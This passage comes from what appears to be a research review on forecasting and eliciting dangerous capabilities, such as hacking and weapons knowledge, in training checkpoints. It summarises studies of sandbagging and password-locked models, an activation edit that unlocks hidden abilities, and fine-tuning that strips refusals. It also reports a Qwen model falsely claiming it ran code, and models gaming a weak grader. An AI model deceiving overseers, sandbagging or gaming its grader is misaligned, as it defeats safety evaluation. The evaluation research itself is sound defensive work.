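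By this test, about two thirds of the heads in the final circuit were identifiable after 0.3 percent of training in OLMo, 0.8 percent in OLMoE and 2 percent in Pythia. These circuits contain only three or four heads, so in OLMo and Pythia "two thirds" means two heads out of three.

The skill was already forming at the time of this early result, so a finding of this kind shows what the checkpoint can do now rather than giving much advance warning. The early circuit was also a poor predictor of the final one. Of all the heads in the circuit either when it first formed or at the end, only about a third were present both times. OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from more than 150 times the even-attention level to 3 times or less.

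Xu switched off the fading heads to test whether they still mattered. Some had come to attend mainly to the first token, and removing those made almost no difference. Others now detected that a token had occurred before, a different step in the same mechanism, and removing one of them still lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. A monitor that tracked only the original pattern would have recorded the skill as declining while the model was still using some of those heads for it. Each model had only one training run, and another seed would probably produce a different set of heads.

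Xu also measured how varied a head's output is across many inputs, as a general sign of specialization. In Pythia's strongest induction head, this measure jumped at about 0.5 billion tokens, while the copying pattern passed the threshold at 6.3 billion. But it also rises in heads that end up doing other things, so a reviewer could use it to detect that something is forming but not to identify what.

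### Forecasting a skill from its precursor

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, went further and treated the early signs as testable forecasts. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so Howe used the strength of previous-token heads as a precursor and measured whether it rose before the copying skill did.

The precursor appeared before the skill in all seven public model suites that Howe checked (five from the Pythia family, plus OLMo and OLMo 2). In Pythia at about 1.07 billion tokens, the precursor had reached 0.37, roughly ten times its starting level, but the models still predicted a repeated random sequence barely better than a new one. At the next checkpoint Howe used, around 2.1 billion tokens, the skill was fully present. OLMo had the precursor at 8 billion tokens and the skill by 12 billion. OLMo 2 had the precursor at 1 billion and the skill by 21 billion,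 but Howe tested no checkpoint in between.

These suites couldn't show whether the precursor predicts the timing of an individual run, because the five Pythia suites used the same batch size and context length and all jumped at the same point. Howe therefore trained 30 two-layer models, identical except for their seeds, on an artificial language. Howe also trained 15 models that could never learn the skill, ten because their training text had no repetition and five because they had only one layer. These 15 served as controls, since a sign that appears in every run, whether or not the model learns the skill, would be useless as an alarm.

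The precursor crossed its threshold a median of 975 training steps before the skill appeared, or about 15 percent of the run. The 30 models showed the precursor in almost exactly the same order as they gained the skill, with a rank correlation of 0.977. An alarm based on training loss predicted this order equally well but came only 50 steps ahead, so it mostly detected the jump as it happened. The precursor raised no alarms in the 15 blocked runs.

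Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new models. The skill appeared within the predicted window in all ten runs of a wider network and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

### Where the forecasts failed

Howe wrote down predictions before the experiments, and several were wrong. In the Pythia suites, the precursor led by more than Howe had expected, and loss was a stronger signal than expected. Howe had also expected the precursor to form in the models trained without repetition, but it never formed in them.

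The alarm did worse in the next test, for which Howe designed a second kind of artificial language in which attending to the previous token is useful for its own sake. The precursor formed and set off a false alarm in all ten blocked runs on that language. Also requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same checkpoint removed the false alarms, but this fix depended on knowing how the mechanism works. With the fix, the alarm gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the runs that did learn the skill.

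The fixed gap of 975 steps did not hold either, because halving the learning rate or the batch size made it about 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, Howe found that a ratio fit better. The skill arrived at about 1.19 times the step at which the precursor (or, in the second language, the combined signal) appeared. The ratio held in five new runs at a learning rate Howe had not tried before. If it held for a frontier model, a precursor on day 30 would give about six days of warning, but nobody has tested that, and Howe has no explanation for the number.

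A more general detector, which needed no knowledge of the skill, did worst. In separate experiments on small networks that suddenly start to generalize after a long delay, it first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. But on fresh runs it raised false alarms, and it turned out to be responding largely to changes Howe had made to the training. This failure matters for dangerous capabilities because regulators would most want a detector that works without knowledge of the mechanism.

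Skills can also fade. In the Pythia model with 70 million weights, the induction score reached 0.93 but had fallen to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Baherwani and colleagues assumed that models keep the skills they learn, and report that this held in their tests. Both results may be right, because the first study measured a pattern of attention and the second measured correct answers. But a search that assumes skills never disappear can miss one that does. A low score for the final model therefore doesn't prove that every earlier checkpoint was equally weak, and a thief could have taken one that scored higher.

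### Forecasting from weaker models

Another approach is to give a weak model some training on the task and measure how its scores change. Snell and colleagues took checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion weights, that did little or no better than chance on four standard tests, and fine-tuned each checkpoint on different amounts of practice data for the test. Scores began to rise at an earlier, weaker checkpoint than without fine-tuning, and more practice data moved that point earlier still.

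The team described each curve as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the skill first shows, B is the score from guessing, and A is how fast the score rises afterward. They then fitted a second formula for how E depends on the amount of practice data D:

E(D) = k · (log D)<sup>α</sup> + C

Reducing D to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt gives a forecast of when a model will show the skill without being fine-tuned. The team checked these forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

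The forecasts worked for up to 4.3 times the training compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on grade-school math, but only about twice the compute on the other two tests. On the math test, one forecast between two successful ones narrowly missed. For a single model, compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so forecasting four times ahead would mean forecasting from a quarter of the way through a run, and forecasting twice ahead would mean doing so from the middle.

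Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a set of difficult programming problems, of which each of the three LLaMA 2 models solved less than 0.2 percent. It predicted that the skill would appear at around 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger model to check the prediction. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

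Later work has tried to avoid both the fine-tuning and the need for the model to succeed at all. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) measured how well models with at most a billion weights predict a frontier model's written reasoning, counting more heavily the tokens that matter for the task. They used this measure to predict how models with up to 32 billion weights would do on reasoning tests.

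Patel and colleagues also had models read expert solutions, and computed 80 statistics such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's top guesses. A combination of these statistics ranked the 18 reasoning models with an average correlation of 0.81 on tests that weren't used to fit it. The method of Koh and colleagues reached 0.33, but they had designed it to compare training data rather than to rank models. The new measures, tracked over a training run, predicted later accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of existing methods.

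That is a longer range than Snell and colleagues achieved, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because one method predicts a score and the other predicts when a score will rise above chance. Patel and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that only a minority of formulas for extrapolating task scores are reliable.

Having a base model read an expert solution is useful for checkpoint review because the model does not have to complete the task itself. It could read the record of a successful intrusion, for example, and the test would give a graded score long before the model first succeeded at one. But the model sees every correct earlier step as it reads, so the score would still need to be checked against real attempts.

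### From copying strings to breaking into networks

The studies of induction heads suggest that a skill can be absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, and this probably carries over to frontier models. Nothing about larger models rules it out, and the loss-threshold results show flat stretches in models of 32 billion weights. Knowledge of weapons may be easier to forecast than hacking skill, because trivia scores rose smoothly from the start while math scores did not. But Barez and colleagues describe a study in which factual recall stalled while the attention heads for it formed, and then improved quickly.

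The forecasting method carries over much less well. Researchers had already identified a precursor for copying, but nobody has published one for finding software flaws or troubleshooting a virus culture. Howe gives the lack of known precursors as the first obstacle to using the method on frontier models. Barez and colleagues add that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective, because researchers studied the finished mechanism and then looked for traces of it in old checkpoints. Howe's tests on new runs are an exception, but they used very small models and covered only one skill.

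Breaking into a network also takes many skills at once, and it's unclear whether that makes the capability arrive more smoothly or more suddenly. If the skills appear at different times and each helps a little, overall performance can rise smoothly even though each skill appears suddenly. If an attack needs all of them, the success rate may stay near zero until the model acquires the last one. The largest jump in the software-repair scores that Qin and colleagues published came when the developers changed the training data, and a reviewer could have learned about that change from the training plan without any forecast. Testing the component skills separately would help in either case, as long as the tester has identified the right ones.

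A better test of precursors for dangerous knowledge is already possible. Howe's method needs models that can't acquire the skill, and a frontier developer is unlikely to train one at full scale just for that. But for biology, the test could use the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. A proposed warning sign for weapons knowledge should rise in the unfiltered model before that model's quiz score does, and stay low in the filtered ones.

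## How much does post-training add, and can the gain be predicted?

A weak score on a base model is reassuring only if post-training won't add much to it. Post-training usually adds a few points on knowledge tests, but it can double the score on reasoning and agent tasks. The size of the gain depends heavily on the data the developer uses. Researchers have found signals in base models that predict part of the gain, but none predicts it closely, and nearly all the evidence comes from math and programming.

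### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Much of the gain in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's final answer or runs its code. This method suits hacking because a program can check whether an attack worked. It is less suited to laboratory biology, where checking a protocol takes physical work.

Researchers disagree about whether post-training creates new abilities or only makes reliable what the base model already does occasionally. A reviewer could in principle find any ability the base model already has by letting it try each task many times, but no number of attempts would reveal one that post-training creates.

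Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. They compared open base models with 7 to 32 billion weights to versions trained with reinforcement learning on math problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every math benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version did when each had 128 attempts per problem.

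The team also tracked one training run. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell. Training apparently made the model favor approaches that often worked, so it rarely tried others that would have solved a few more problems.

A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach some right answers by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems the base model had solved. For 24 out of 25, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. They saw the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

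Even so, the base model's pass@k doesn't limit what post-training as a whole can do. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. It beat its base model at every number of attempts. A developer with access to a stronger model can therefore add abilities that sampling the base model would not have shown.

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA reached a different conclusion about reinforcement learning in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model beat the starting model on a broad set of pass@k tests, including tasks the starting model failed regardless of the number of attempts. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some math tests where the starting model was already strong,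 training did not widen the range of problems it could solve.

Both results may be right. Yue and colleagues mostly tested shorter training on math and code, and they leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually beat the base model. The ProRL team started with a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so their experiment doesn't show what the same training would do to a checkpoint taken before any post-training.

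### The newest replies

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues on easy problems. It examined 29 grade-school math problems that a small math model solved after reinforcement learning, but that the base model got wrong when it gave its single most likely answer. The base model solved these problems 23.5 percent of the time when sampled once, and it solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Most of the gain from short training came from better formatting, although longer training modestly improved reasoning.

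Two papers propose ways past the apparent limit. *BroRL* (2025) proposes giving the model more attempts at each problem during training, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for training on problems in a planned order. The evidence on extra attempts is mixed. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Bansal and colleagues found that extra attempts did not change their small model's final result.

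The base model's pass@k is not a reliable ceiling on hacking ability after post-training. Yue and colleagues suggest that training a model to act repeatedly in an environment might produce new abilities, and hacking involves this kind of repeated action. Sampling can also miss an existing ability. If a base model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 128 attempts have about a 1 percent chance of showing it. A developer running millions of attempts during training would see many successes and could reinforce them.

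### Reinforcement learning on early checkpoints

Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from a 50-billion-token pretraining run. For the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, this raised pass@1 on grade-school math from about 2 percent to about 18 percent. For checkpoints from about 10 billion tokens on, it worked as well as the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, at least when the fine-tuning data had one worked solution per problem.

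Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before this training generally had a higher pass@k afterward. This supports using repeated attempts to predict which checkpoint will probably solve more problems after training, but not how many points any of them will gain.

Bansal and colleagues also offer an explanation for the dispute. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32, so the models could solve a wider range of problems. When supervised fine-tuning came first, it raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered that score slightly. They suspect that fine-tuning on worked solutions leaves the model with less to discover during reinforcement learning.

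This can't be the whole explanation. For their math tests, Yue and colleagues also used models that had gone straight from base model to reinforcement learning, and the range of problems those models could solve still narrowed. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while some crossovers in the earlier study appeared only after hundreds. The checkpoints Bansal and colleagues used had also seen far less text, so they had more left to learn.

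Reinforcement learning helped less on harder competition math. The team tried to increase the gain with a base model four times as large and with 10 billion extra tokens of math-rich pretraining data. The larger model started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller one did. The extra data increased the gain substantially. If hacking works the same way, adding security material to pretraining would increase what reinforcement learning can later add, and a reviewer would learn more about the likely gain from the data plan than from the model's size.

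### Predicting which problems will improve

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) tested whether it is possible to predict which problems a model will get better at after post-training. Duan studied two starting models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, and eighteen post-training runs, most of them done by other groups. The starting models usually got 256 attempts at each competition math problem, and the post-trained models got 64. Duan then looked at the problems that the starting model solved in less than about a tenth of its attempts.

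The runs largely agreed on which of these problems improved. From this agreement, Duan estimated that a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of about 0.9 with the average gain per problem. So the gains follow a pattern, but that pattern is hard to see before training.

Signals from the starting model saw only part of it. They included how often the model already solved a problem and how probable it found a correct solution. The best of them had a correlation of 0.36 with a new run's gains on one model and 0.17 on the other. One existing post-trained version of the same model, from an unrelated run, did better, at 0.52 and 0.34. (These four figures refer to single runs, which are noisier than the average, so they aren't as far below the limit as they look.)

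Some of the existing version's advantage came from measuring every gain against the same starting score. When Duan used separate measurements of the starting score, the existing version's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, compared with 0.28 and 0.16 for the best signal from the starting model.

Final scores were easier to predict than gains. The best predictors available before training explained 54 and 58 percent of the explainable variation in final accuracy on the two models, but only 30 and 24 percent of the variation in gains. This is somewhat encouraging for a regulator, who cares about what the finished model can do rather than how much it improved. But the final score is easier to predict partly because it includes the ability the model had at the start.

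A new frontier model has no post-trained version from which to predict gains, and one from another model family may not help. Across Duan's two starting models, the gains on the same problems had a correlation of only 0.25. A developer could instead fully post-train one early checkpoint and use the result to judge later checkpoints of the same run. Nobody appears to have tested this approach for hacking, and two small math models are weak evidence that it would work.

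### Predicting later checkpoints from earlier ones

Zhao and colleagues at Meta saved a checkpoint of MobileLLM-R2, a model with 2.5 billion weights, every 50,000 training steps. They put each checkpoint through the same post-training and measured how well it could then use software tools. They then fitted a formula to predict the post-trained score from the original checkpoint's scores on 20 ordinary benchmarks and its sampling lift (pass@16 minus pass@1).

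The team fitted the formula only on checkpoints from before step 500,000 and used it to predict the scores of later ones. The predictions tracked the measured scores on a plot, though the team doesn't report a numerical error. This is the right kind of test for checkpoint review, but an easy one, because the forecast covered only the last 100,000 of 600,000 pretraining steps. One run also provides only about nine checkpoints for the fit, fewer than the formula's 21 inputs, so the formula could predict the overall trend correctly without showing which inputs matter.

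In a separate comparison, the team applied two stages of supervised fine-tuning to five checkpoints. The table shows scores before fine-tuning and scores on related but harder tests afterward. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Checkpoint | HumanEval before | LiveCodeBench after | MMLU before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, step 200,000 | 36.6% | 21.9% | 48.1% | 29.2% |
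| Pretraining, step 400,000 | 42.1% | 26.8% | 52.6% | 32.1% |
| Pretraining, step 600,000 | 51.2% | 27.9% | 58.9% | 35.6% |
| Mid-training stage, halfway | 43.3% | 32.6% | 61.0% | 41.5% |
| Mid-training stage, end | 43.9% | 38.6% | 54.4% | 35.7% |

Early in the mid-training stage, the programming score before fine-tuning fell by about 8 points, while the score after fine-tuning rose by almost 5. A reviewer who tested only the raw checkpoints would have thought the model was getting worse at programming. The fall in knowledge near the end of that stage seems to have been real, because the science score after fine-tuning fell too.

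The post-training data can matter more than the checkpoint. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their model on long reasoning problems alone, it solved none of the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With agent data alone it solved 25.4 percent, and with both kinds 27 percent. No test of the checkpoint could have predicted which score the finished model would get. The reviewer needs to know the developer's post-training plan, or assume that a capable person will choose the data best suited to the dangerous task.

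### Predicting from computing power alone

Another approach ignores the checkpoint's scores and looks at how much computation went into pretraining. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for about 7,000 models. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve meant to lie above 98 percent of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining:

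attainable score = y<sub>0</sub> + L · σ(a + β · log<sub>10</sub> C)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The constants y<sub>0</sub>, L, a and β set the curve's floor, height, position and steepness.

At 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly the compute used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model, the curve gives scores of 54 percent on the hardest level of a competition math test and 56 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. A safety reviewer needs an upper estimate like this because the average model's score is a poor guide to what a skilled developer could achieve.

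Zhang and colleagues checked the curves on models released later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2 percent. In math, the curve kept rising because newer models scored higher with the same amount of pretraining. They note that a new training recipe could raise any of the other curves in the same way.

They also found that base models were close to the curve on knowledge tests but far below it in math and in following instructions. That agrees with the small changes in weapons-knowledge scores after post-training, and it suggests that a base model's hacking score would understate the finished model's ability more than its weapons-knowledge score would. But the curves come from open models and harmless benchmarks, and applying them to the largest commercial models would mean extrapolating beyond most of the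 data.

### When the weaker checkpoint finishes ahead

A checkpoint can score lower than an earlier one and still be the better starting point for post-training. In *No Second Run*, the untuned score of 801-30B fell from 61.41 at step 159,000 to 60.76 at step 210,000. After the same brief fine-tuning, the later checkpoint scored higher, at 66.83 compared with 66.22. These differences are too small to prove much on their own, but they fit the pattern in the team's other checkpoints, where tuned scores rose while untuned scores stayed flat.

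The team describes how a model responds to fine-tuning with a learning curve:

score = a + k · log<sub>10</sub>(data)

Data is measured as a multiple of the amount at the first test, so a is the score at that test and k is the gain from each tenfold increase in data. Each further gain of k points therefore takes ten times as much data as the one before.

In this hypothetical example, two checkpoints are fine-tuned, and x is log<sub>10</sub> of the amount of data, in multiples of the starting amount. Checkpoint A scores 60 + 2x and checkpoint B scores 55 + 6x. With the starting amount, A leads by 5 points. The scores are equal at x = 1.25, or about 18 times the starting data. Beyond that, B leads, and at 100 times the starting data it scores 67 to A's 64. A reviewer who fine-tuned both on only the starting amount would have wrongly picked A as the greater risk.

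Something similar happened when the team fine-tuned 801-30B and Qwen3-30B for tool use. At step 55 of fine-tuning, 801-30B scored 31.32 and Qwen3-30B scored 40.04. Their fitted slopes were 8.62 and 3.33 points per tenfold increase in steps. By step 697 the 801 model was ahead, and it finished at 48.65 against 46.26. With the step 55 scores and the fitted slopes, the formula predicts a crossing at around step 2,400, more than three times too late. Learning curves are therefore more useful for predicting that one model may overtake another than for predicting when.

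These curves can also start flat. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, Qwen3-30B scored zero on its first three tests, up to step 120, and reached 8.76 percent by step 1,922. Anyone who stopped at step 120 would have had no slope to extrapolate. The team used these curves to compare different models and has not yet tried them on checkpoints from a single run.

In the same work, 801-30B scored 38.9 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known software flaws, after the team's brief fine-tuning with no reinforcement learning. Qwen3.6-35B, which had been through its developer's full post-training, scored 24.2 percent. Without a score for the untuned model, the size of the gain is unknown. But brief general-purpose fine-tuning was enough to bring a base model to a substantial level of hacking skill, probably because its base training included so much agent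 data.

### Can a model train for too long?

More pretraining doesn't always make a model better after post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same instruction tuning, the longer-trained checkpoint scored over 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks. Their explanation is that long training makes the weights more sensitive to change, so fine-tuning damages more of what the model has already learned.

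That model was trained on 3,000 tokens per weight. Olmo 3's larger version was trained on about 170 per weight in pretraining, and 801-30B on about 390. The tuned scores of 801-30B were still rising near the end, so the effect may matter mainly for small models trained for a very long time, but it does mean that the last checkpoint isn't always the one an attacker would want.

### Tools and extra computation

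A model's abilities can also grow after training has ended. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a model without retraining it from scratch, including access to tools, better prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. To compare these techniques, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement, which they called the compute-equivalent gain.

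Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of what the original training cost. These are estimates from published benchmark results for models of that period. Developers have since made several of the techniques, such as long written reasoning and tool use, part of ordinary post-training, so a reviewer can't simply multiply a current model's computation by five.

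The idea is still useful for checkpoints. If a technique is worth a fivefold increase in training compute, a checkpoint saved a fifth of the way through a run could, with the technique, match the finished base model without it. This works only for skills that grow steadily with training, and it would fail for a skill that depends on agent data introduced at the end.

Using more computation when running the model can matter just as much. A model that succeeds at an attack 2 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. That helps an attacker who isn't stopped after the first few failures. A search tool can supply facts the model never learned, just as relevant abstracts in the prompt did for the filtered biology models. Outsiders can make many of these improvements long after a review has ended.

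### Why a threshold for checkpoints needs a margin

Suppose a finished model needs stronger safeguards once it scores T on some test. A checkpoint that scores just below T is already a serious warning, because it will probably pass T after post-training. The level that triggers an alarm during training should therefore be lower:

alarm level = T − (g + u + r + e)

In this formula, g is the gain from the rest of training, u is the gain from tools and extra computation, r is the progress the model could make before its next review, and e allows for error in the test. The sum in brackets is the safety margin. To avoid counting the same gain twice, g should exclude any progress already covered by r and any improvement the reviewer's own fine-tuning has already brought out.

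In an invented example, T = 60 for a set of hacking tasks, and a developer's earlier models gained an average of 17 points after the checkpoint test, with a largest gain of 25. The developer also allows 8 points for tools, 4 for progress before the next review and 3 for error. A margin based on the average gain is then 32 points, which puts the alarm at 28. A margin based on the largest gain is 40 points, which puts the alarm at 20. A checkpoint that scores 24 would set off the alarm only under the second rule. That rule is more cautious but will raise more false alarms, partly because its margin covers every unfavorable possibility happening at once.

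Subtracting the margin from T also becomes unreliable at the bottom of the scale. If the margin is larger than T, even a checkpoint that scores zero sets off the alarm, so the test can't clear any checkpoint. The reviewer then needs an easier test, for example one that measures single steps of an attack.

The gain from post-training, g, is the hardest number to estimate. The best evidence would be tests of the same developer's previous models, both as checkpoints and after post-training. A reviewer should allow for a gain near the top of the range found in those tests, just as Zhang and colleagues fit a curve above nearly all models. The estimate goes out of date when the post-training recipe changes, so a developer who lengthens reinforcement learning or adds security data would need to measure the gain again.

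The margin should also differ by subject. For weapons knowledge, a few points may cover the change from post-training. For agent skills, the margin may have to be very large. MiMo-V2.5 solved about twice as many software-repair tasks after post-training, though the two tests used different scaffolds.

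## How can a test miss an ability the checkpoint already has?

A checkpoint can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the test didn't bring the ability out, and the score is the same in both cases. To see how often tests miss an ability that is present, researchers have deliberately hidden abilities in models and measured how much each elicitation method recovers. Fine-tuning on a few correct examples has usually recovered most of the hidden ability, while prompting has been much less reliable. These models had already learned the ability thoroughly before they were trained to hide it, so the results are only a rough guide to unfinished checkpoints.

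*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as *exhibiting* an ability if it does a task well when asked, and *possessing* it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt that supplies the ability itself, such as a dictionary in a translation test, doesn't count. This definition of possessing an ability is too narrow for a checkpoint that someone might steal, because a thief can fine-tune the model as well as prompt it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, identifying dangerous capabilities requires testing a model at the upper limit of its abilities.

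### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. Because the password still worked, they knew how well the models could answer.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and competition math, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Demonstrations from a weaker model raised scores above that model's own level, but often left them far below the level reached with the password, and adding more of them did not help. The team notes that this weakens the conclusions of tests like Anthropic's on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

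The team also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to grade answers but no demonstrations. This method recovered most of the programming ability when the locked model's answers were already fairly good. It did worse on math, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it produced few correct solutions to reinforce. A base checkpoint that almost never succeeds at a hacking task would be hard to train this way for the same reason.

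Researchers also use locked models as stand-ins for models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared elicitation methods on such models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in that study, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which adds fixed numbers to a model's activations as it runs, failed.

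Le and colleagues found an edit to the activations that does work. They compared the activations of a model in its locked and unlocked states to find the direction in which they differ, then changed each activation like this:

h → h − (h · v)v + tv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction (with length 1), and t is the unlocked model's value along it. In one small model, the locked model's value was −28 and the unlocked model's was 68. Accuracy stayed low until the edit moved the value about 60 percent of the way, then jumped, which helps explain why smaller nudges had failed. Across eleven locked models with up to 32 billion weights, the edit recovered 94 to 101 percent of the hidden performance. A direction found with school science questions also unlocked hidden answers on the WMDP weapons quiz.

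The method needs examples of the model in its unlocked state, which a reviewer of an ordinary checkpoint usually wouldn't have. It also failed on models protected by circuit breaking.

Fine-tuning needs only a small number of correct demonstrations, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely used way to recover hidden abilities.

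### A blind search for hidden hacking skill

In most of these experiments, the testers knew what was hidden. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) instead gave one team five models and asked which were hiding something. Two were, and one of those hid its ability only on a set of hacking challenges.

The testers first spent 160 hours without fine-tuning and classified one of the five models correctly. Prompting misled them because even unrelated prompts sometimes raised the scores of models with no hidden abilities. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, they classified two correctly. Fine-tuning on a single demonstration of the task was their best method, but they ran out of time to set it up for tasks that use tools, so they missed the model with the hidden hacking skill. Later analysis showed that one demonstration would have raised that model's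 score on hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points.

When a model hid its ability on only one task, demonstrations of other tasks did not reliably recover that ability. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that training a model on a subject where it had not learned to hide its ability did little to recover its ability in the subjects where it had. Fine-tuning a checkpoint only on harmless programming tasks could therefore leave hacking skill undetected.

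Unlike these models, an ordinary base checkpoint has had no training to hide its abilities, so they should be easier to bring out. But it may also lack these models' training in doing the task well on request, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden abilities may be less prominent in a model than the ones they locked. They also trained very small models with a lock from the start of training. These took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning, though the total was still small.

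### Did fine-tuning reveal the ability or teach it?

In Taylor and colleagues' test, the password raised the model's hacking score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning added far more than the lock had hidden. Some models with no hidden ability also gained about 10 points on a test after one demonstration. A higher score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the checkpoint already had the ability, which matters when a reviewer wants to know which stage of training produced the ability.

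*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for separating the two effects. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) took a more practical approach in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They fine-tuned models but let only a small share of the trainable weights change, on the theory that a model needs less change to show a behavior it already has than to learn a new one.

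For example, one Qwen model was known to occasionally claim it had run code when it had not. When the team let only 5 percent of the trainable weights change, training produced this behavior at 64 percent of the strength reached with unrestricted training. For two behaviors that earlier searches had not found in the model, the figure was zero. The study looked at hidden behaviors rather than skills, so it doesn't show that the method would work for hacking.

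### When good demonstrations are scarce

A model may be able to do things that no available expert can demonstrate or grade well. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* describes attempts to recover hidden abilities with help only from weaker models. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* reports the results for gpt-oss-120b, whose hidden abilities were in math, science and programming.

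Fine-tuning on a very weak model's answers recovered only 40 percent of the math performance. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always failed, because the model learned to write wrong answers that the weak grader accepted. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88 to 99 percent. Fine-tuning alone on ten verified correct answers recovered almost as much, 83 to 99 percent. But when the model could distinguish training from ordinary use, the combined method recovered only 36 percent of the math performance with the weakest supervisor, down from 88 percent.

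These were short tasks with known answers. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods meant for tasks beyond human supervision and found none that reliably handled all three of the difficulties it studied. The problem is smaller for hacking, where a program can often grade the results, than for novel weapons expertise, where a tester would have no reliable grader and, in many cases, no good demonstration.

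### Why early checkpoints are free of one source of error

A finished assistant often scores badly on dangerous tasks it could do because it refuses them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues measured this effect for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). They removed most refusals from Llama 3 assistants by fine-tuning them on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers, then compared each model before and after. They tested the models on the chemistry part of WMDP and on 39 questions based on it, which were more openly dangerous and which the models had to answer in their own words.

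| Model | Refused open questions, before → after | Multiple-choice score, before → after | Open questions correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 80% → 8% | 54% → 52% | 18% → 15% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 46% → 8% | 64% → 64% | 15% → 15% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 64% → 21% | 66% → 66% | 15% → 23% |

The multiple-choice scores hardly changed, so the models had the knowledge all along, and their refusals were not evidence either way. In the same study, OpenAI's o1 got at least 70 percent of the multiple-choice questions right but complied with at most 15 percent of the open-ended ones, so a refusal rate could be misleading for a commercial model too.

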